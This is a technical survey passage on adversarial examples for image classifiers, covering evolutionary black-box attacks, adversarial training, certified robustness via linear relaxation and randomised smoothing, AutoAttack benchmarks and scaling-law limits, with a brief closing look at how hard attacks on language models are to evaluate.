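The photographs were as large as 2,100 by 2,800 pixels, so the test is more realistic than one on CIFAR-10. But Kim and Woo judged the size of the changes by eye and reported no distances. Their program also stretches every altered image to the full brightness range. If the original pixel values are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, stretching alone gives an MSE of 0.0033, more than three times the maximum under a limit of 8/255. The strength of their penalty is also unclear, because the same γ has 255 times the effect when pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1.

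#### Learning which changes belong together

Covariance matrix adaptation (CMA-ES), the bell-curve search that Meunier and colleagues used in a simplified form, can serve either stage. Each candidate perturbation has the form

$$\delta_i = m + \sigma v_i, \qquad v_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C)$$

where m is the centre of the curve, σ is the step size and C is the covariance matrix, which records which pixel values changed together in the successful candidates. If brightening two neighbouring pixels has helped, later candidates tend to brighten both.

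The matrix has n(n + 1)/2 separate entries, which is 4.7 million for a CIFAR-10 image and 36 billion for an Inception-v3 input. A few thousand queries are far too few to learn that many entries, so attackers have to simplify the problem. The survey by Dong and colleagues describes a 2019 attack by Kuang and colleagues that uses the classifier's scores to search over compressed perturbations, judging each candidate by both its success and its size.

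EvoIBA, published by Tajima and Ono in 2024, keeps only one variance per coordinate, which cuts the number of covariance entries from n(n + 1)/2 to n. It needs only the classifier's final label and minimises the L2 distance to the original among images that keep the wrong label, so it also minimises the MSE. According to the survey, it starts from fractal patterns and searches near the decision boundary, with occasional jumps. It is the newest attack in the survey's comparison that tries to reduce the L2 distance to an original image. Most of the evolutionary attacks from 2025 and 2026 in the survey search for prompts, documents or strategies to use against language models and agents.

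Some attacks aim to make the perturbation look innocent rather than harder to see. In 2019, Jere and colleagues used differential evolution and CMA-ES to evolve a small mark that looks like an ordinary scratch, so viewers who notice it wouldn't be suspicious.

### Evolution without an original image

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune also used evolution to produce their unrecognisable images, but the fitness was only the network's confidence in a class, not closeness to a photograph. MSE has no obvious meaning for these images because there is no original to subtract. Measuring it from an unrelated photograph doesn't help, because the result doesn't depend on whether the network was fooled. If an image's pixel values are uniformly random between 0 and 1, its expected MSE from any photograph is at least 1/12, or 0.083, which is 85 times the maximum when each pixel value can change by at most 8/255.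 The important facts about such an image are the network's confidence and whether people see any object in it.

Nesmachnow and Toutouh also search without an original, but they want images that people can recognise. They use a generative adversarial network, whose generator is trained to produce pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The attacker chooses a class k, such as the digit 3, and the search evolves the generator's input z, a list of 100 numbers for MNIST or 80 for CIFAR-10. The generator turns each list into a picture g(z, k), and the attack succeeds if the classifier gives that picture a label other than k.

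They compared two fitness functions:

$$f_1 = 1 - p_{(1)}, \qquad f_2 = 1 - \big(p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}\big) + 1 - p_k$$

Here $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the highest and second-highest confidences, and $p_k$ is the confidence in the intended class. f₁ rewards any uncertainty, even if the label is right, while f₂ also rewards low confidence in the intended class. f₂ reaches its maximum of 2 when two wrong classes tie at 50%, while a wrong answer with 98% confidence scores about 1.02.

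| Dataset | Wrong labels with f₁ | Wrong labels with f₂ | Wrong labels with f₂ in a local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24% | 35% | 27% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58% | 75% | 55% |

These percentages are shares of all images generated during the search, including early failures and near-copies of earlier successes, so they can't be compared with POBA-GA's rates, which count original images. With f₂, the number of wrongly labelled images ranged from 1,698 for the digit 9 to 108,399 for the digit 3.

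The local search in the last column changes one list at a time and restarts when it gets stuck. With the same number of evaluations, the evolutionary search found 28% more misclassified images on MNIST and 36% more on CIFAR-10. A population seems to help more here than in Lapid and colleagues' pixel search, although the comparison doesn't separate the population's effect from crossover's.

The evidence for the images' true classes is weak. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could correctly classify all the generated images, which number in the millions, but they describe no test with human viewers. Both fitness functions reward uncertainty, and a digit drawn halfway between a 3 and a 9 can make a classifier uncertain. A person might also hesitate over that image, in which case the classifier's answer isn't clearly wrong.

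Having a panel of people label the pictures without knowing the intended class would be a better test than measuring MSE. The MSE to the nearest training image can be large even for an ordinary new 3, because its strokes fall on different pixels from those of every 3 in the training set. An attacker could also fix a starting list z₀ and measure the MSE between g(z₀, k) and the final picture, but a small change in the list can move or reshape the whole digit, which gives a large MSE even though the digit is still a clear 3.

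## How far training and certification raise the error needed

To stop small perturbations from flipping a classification, a developer has to train a classifier whose decision boundary is further from the images. If attacks fail within a budget, the boundary has probably moved, although a stronger attack may still succeed. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), researchers quickly showed that the tests behind most proposed defences were incorrect or incomplete. A proof is better evidence than failed attacks because it shows that no perturbation below a certain size changes the classification.

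### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a small loss on the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, look for weights that give a small loss on the worst perturbation of each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

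Here θ stands for the weights, y is the true class, and 𝔼 is the average over labelled images. The maximisation inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimisation outside them is the developer's. For CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 grey levels, one training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and add a random perturbation within the budget to each.
2. Move every pixel value by α = 2 grey levels in the direction that raises the loss, and clip the total change to the budget:

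$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y))\big)$$

3. Repeat the move until the attack has made seven.
4. Compute the loss on the perturbed images with their true labels, and shift the weights to lower it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The next batch faces an attack on the updated network, so the network can't simply memorise a fixed set of adversarial examples.

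The last step treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. A ReLU network isn't smooth and seven moves don't find the exact maximum, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

The method also depends on the attack coming close to the worst case. To check this, Mądry and colleagues started their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The attack found many different perturbations with almost the same loss. This suggests that other gradient attacks won't find perturbations with much higher loss, although rare exceptions are possible.

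Adversarial training failed when the training attack was too weak or the network was too small. With a large perturbation budget, a network trained only on FGSM images learned to handle those images but had no resistance to attacks that took repeated gradient steps. Small networks trained against the multi-step attack gave every image the same label.

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network, budget 8/255 | Accuracy |
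|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| Transfer from another adversarially trained copy, 7 steps | 64.2% |
| Transfer from an ordinary network, 7 steps | 86.0% |

With ordinary training, the same kind of network reached 95.2% on unaltered images, so the defence lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points. Independent tests also supported its results. Athalye and colleagues found only two defences free of masked gradients, and both used adversarial training. Under their attacks, this one kept 47% accuracy at an L-infinity distance of 0.031, and the other kept 15% at 0.015.

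#### The gain in size

These success rates roughly indicate how much larger the perturbation has to be. The network withstood the 20-step attack on 52% of the images it had classified correctly, so the minimal L-infinity distance for the median correctly classified image is about 8 grey levels, or less if a stronger attack exists.

In Brendel and colleagues' comparison, the lowest median RMS distortion for undefended CIFAR-10 networks was 0.60 grey levels. If the decision boundary is flat and the gradient entries follow a normal distribution, an attacker can reach the boundary by changing every pixel value by 0.75 grey levels. Raising that change to 8 grey levels multiplies the MSE by more than 100. This factor is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the networks differ, and it applies only to attackers who respect the L-infinity limit.

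### Why resistance under one measure may not carry over

If a classifier withstands every perturbation with an L-infinity distance of up to 8/255, it also withstands every perturbation with an L2 distance of up to 8/255, because no single value in the image can change by more than the L2 distance. For a CIFAR-10 image, this guarantees robustness only up to an MSE of 0.00000032, which is less than the median of 0.0000056 needed to flip the classification in undefended networks. Any further L2 robustness has to be measured separately.

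Two linear classifiers show how much the measures can differ. Classifier A uses a single pixel value, while classifier B weights all 3,072 equally.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Change that flips the answer | 0.1 in one pixel value | 0.02 in every pixel value |
| L-infinity distance | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| L2 distance | 0.1 | 1.11 |
| MSE | 0.0000033 | 0.0004 |
| Withstands an L-infinity budget of 8/255 | yes | no |
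| Withstands an L2 budget of 0.5 | no | yes |

For a linear classifier, the smallest L-infinity distance that flips the classification is the score gap divided by the sum of the absolute weights, while the smallest L2 distance is the gap divided by the length of the weight vector. Training against L-infinity attacks therefore favours a few large weights over many small ones, which can leave the classifier vulnerable to large changes in a few pixels.

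Athalye and colleagues note that training a neural network only on L-infinity examples gives it limited robustness under other measures. Mądry and colleagues, however, report that their MNIST network, trained with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, was still quite accurate at an L2 distance of 4.5, an MSE of 0.026. They tested it only with projected gradient descent, which missed many adversarial examples in Croce and Hein's L2 comparison, so the result is weak evidence that robustness carries over to other measures.

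### Proofs for small networks

A proof of robustness has to cover every perturbation within the budget, including those no attack has tried. One approach replaces the network with a simpler one that can produce every output the real network can, as well as others it can't. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) builds on a method of this kind by Wong and Kolter.

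The method first computes a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the input a of each ReLU, given the perturbation budget. If l is negative and u is positive, it then allows any output z that satisfies

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge a, \qquad z \le \frac{u\,(a-l)}{u-l}$$

Suppose the input lies between −1 and 3. For an input of 0, a real ReLU outputs 0, but these conditions allow anything up to 0.75. Because all the conditions are linear, finding the smallest possible margin of the true class becomes a linear programme, which computers can solve exactly. If that margin is positive against every wrong class, no perturbation within the budget can flip the classification. If it isn't, the image may still be safe, because the smallest margin may come from outputs that the real network can't produce.

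Developers can also train a network to raise this lower bound on the margin. However, the computation grows with the square of the network's size in the worst case, so the original method works only for small networks.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid the size limit by certifying a different classifier. They take any network f and build a smoothed classifier g, which gives the answer that f gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the image:

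$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big(f(x+u)=c\big), \qquad u \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose that f answers A for at least a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than one half. The proof finds how far an attacker can move the image before A could lose its majority:

1. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ.
2. Consider every possible f that answers A on a share p of the original cloud. The worst one for the defender answers A as rarely as possible on the shifted cloud. It gives wrong answers where the shifted cloud is densest relative to the original, which is at the points furthest along δ. Its boundary is therefore flat and perpendicular to δ.
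3. Along δ, the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For A to have a share p, the boundary has to be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ used earlier.
4. The shift brings the image closer to this boundary by the length of δ, so the share of A falls to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

5. This is more than one half as long as

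$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

R is the certified radius. If the second most common answer has a share of at most q, the general formula is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(q)\big)$$

The two formulas agree when q = 1 − p. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger L2 radius from p and q alone, because the flat-boundary classifier in step 2 would fail just beyond R.

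For example, take noise with σ = 0.5 and a lower bound of 0.99 on p. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, the radius is

$$R = 0.5 \times 2.33 = 1.16, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1.16^2}{150{,}528} = 0.000009$$

No perturbation with an MSE below 0.000009, or 0.76 grey levels RMS, can change the smoothed classifier's classification of this 224 by 224 image. The smoothing noise has an MSE of 0.25, about 27,800 times as much.

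Ford and colleagues showed that a 1% error rate in noise implies a nearby error. With the same 1% error rate, smoothing guarantees that the answer of the smoothed classifier g does not change within 2.33σ of the original image. The underlying network can still have adversarial examples closer than that, but the vote over noisy copies of them still gives the original answer.

#### Results on ImageNet

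An ordinary network rarely sees noisy images in training, so Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with added Gaussian noise. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the given size.

| Certified L2 radius | MSE, millionths | Noise σ, as published | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
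|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 6.6 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 27 | 0.50 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 60 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

The noise level given for a radius of 2.0 is probably a misprint, because with 100,000 noisy copies per image, the method can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ = 0.5.

At σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier gets 57% of images right, and almost two thirds of those have a certified radius of at least 1.0. The median minimal MSE for correctly classified images is therefore at least 6.6 millionths. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the lowest median that attacks found was 0.075 millionths, so smoothing raised the MSE needed by a factor of about 88 or more. Smoothing also greatly reduced accuracy, since an ordinary Inception-v3 gets 78% of ImageNet images right.

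The formula for the radius doesn't depend on the number of pixel values, so the same radius corresponds to a smaller MSE on a larger image. But a larger image can tolerate more noise. Averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels turns a 224 by 224 image into a 56 by 56 one and reduces the noise to a quarter. The larger image could therefore tolerate four times the noise and have four times the radius, which gives the same MSE as for the smaller image.

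#### What the certificate costs and leaves open

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it. It uses 100 noisy copies to guess the most common answer, then 100,000 more to calculate a lower bound on that answer's share. If the bound is no higher than one half, the program abstains. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Predicting without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds for 100 copies of an ImageNet image, but with that few copies the program abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker can also make it abstain often by moving an image almost to the edge of its certified radius, where no answer has a clear majority.

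The certificate covers only L2 distance. If every pixel value in a 224 by 224 image changes by the same amount, a radius of 1.16 covers changes of at most 0.76 grey levels. The certificate therefore does not cover most perturbations within an L-infinity budget of 8/255. It also does not show that the classification is correct, since a smoothed classifier can give the same wrong answer throughout a large radius.

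### Measuring success within a fixed budget

Most adversarially trained networks have no certificate, so researchers compare them by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier gets right both before and after an attack. AutoAttack, a standard test from 2020, makes these comparisons fairer by running the same four attacks on every classifier: FAB, Square Attack and two modified versions of projected gradient descent. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. Square Attack uses no gradients, so it can expose some defences that rely on gradient masking.

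RobustBench ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Each of its two CIFAR-10 rankings measures accuracy at a single perturbation limit, which allows an MSE of up to 0.00098 (L-infinity) or 0.000081 (L2). Croce and Hein note that FAB can measure accuracy across all limits in one run, whereas projected gradient descent needs a new run for each. A published curve of accuracy against perturbation limit would show directly how far a defence had raised the minimal MSE.

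AutoAttack's result is still an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because all four of its attacks can miss an adversarial example. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that 40 steps of projected gradient descent alone usually give an accuracy only about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack does. For adversarially trained networks, the choice between these tests therefore affects the measured accuracy much less than the choice of defence.

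In 2024, their best classifier set a CIFAR-10 record of 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, up from 71.07%. It classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, and the attack made it misclassify 21% of those. In 2017, the network of Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% under a weaker test.

### More data, larger networks and the human ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues reached this accuracy after studying how robustness changes with the size of the network and the amount of training data. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images made by generative models. They then fitted formulas for the loss such as

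$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The other letters are constants chosen to fit the results. In the full formula, B and E also depend on how closely the artificial images resemble real ones.

Extra computation was best spent increasing network size (N) and the amount of training data (D) at about the same rate when the artificial images were good, but more of it had to go toward network size when they were poor. The formulas implied that a leading earlier classifier, with 267 million weights, was too large for its amount of training data. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger one.

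But the formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfect data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. The record classifier used a little over 10²¹ operations. Any prediction across nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain, but the gap is so wide that scaling alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Better training methods could change the estimate.

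To find out why accuracy might stop at 90%, three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 images that the record classifier got wrong under AutoAttack. On average, they labelled about 64% correctly. If people labelled all the other attacked images correctly, human accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

The team judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people had chosen the same wrong class. Without the invalid images, the classifier's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The images have an MSE of at most 0.00098, much lower than in the experiments where Sharif and colleagues found that people misnamed altered pictures.

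Adversarial training may explain part of this. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, which found that perturbations made by attacking a robust network fool people more easily. When a network no longer responds to patterns people can't see, the attacker has to change features people use too.

The human figure is less reliable than its two decimal places suggest, because all three participants belonged to the team and saw only images that had already fooled the network. Based on the reported drop in accuracy, they would also have got about 11% to 15% of the unaltered versions wrong, which accounts for three or four of the ten missing percentage points. The close match between the human estimate and the predicted limit may therefore be partly a coincidence. Still, 100% is the wrong target for this test, because a classifier can't be expected to keep the original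 label when the object has changed.

### Whether fixed budgets matter for security

A real attacker doesn't have to stay within 8/255, and may not care about most of the errors that the test counts. Zhang and Evans point out that labelling a malicious program as harmless usually does more damage than the reverse. They score each pair of true and wrong classes by the harm that mistake would do, and train the network to be certifiably robust only against the harmful mistakes. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this greatly reduced the harmful errors with little loss of ordinary accuracy. They had to invent the harm scores because neither dataset has an obvious security use.

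Average accuracy also understates what an attacker can do by choosing among several images. The record CIFAR-10 classifier withstands AutoAttack on 79% of the images it classifies correctly. If failures were independent, an attacker with ten such images would have a 91% chance of being able to flip at least one.

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2025) accept that small-perturbation tests are a simplification, but defend them because passing them is necessary, though not sufficient, for robustness, and because researchers can define the problem exactly. With images, an attacker can follow a gradient towards a clear goal, and automatic attacks find worse cases than people do. Attacks on language models are harder to study because text can't change by tiny amounts, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. People working by hand often find the strongest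 of these attacks, so a developer can't search automatically for the worst case. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes results hard to repeat.

Rando and colleagues conclude that the field's problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate, and warn that another decade of work may bring little progress. They also present the opposing view, that the work looks harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real threats. Supporters of this view argue that newer models are already harder to attack, and that several layers of safeguards may reduce the risk enough even if none is perfect. Rando and colleagues reply that fewer successful attacks on average don't show that the worst case has improved.

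The history of image classifiers supports caution in evaluating defences. Researchers could state the goal in one line and compute gradients exactly, yet most early defences failed when others tested them properly. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Rando and colleagues still describe robustness to small perturbations as largely unsolved.
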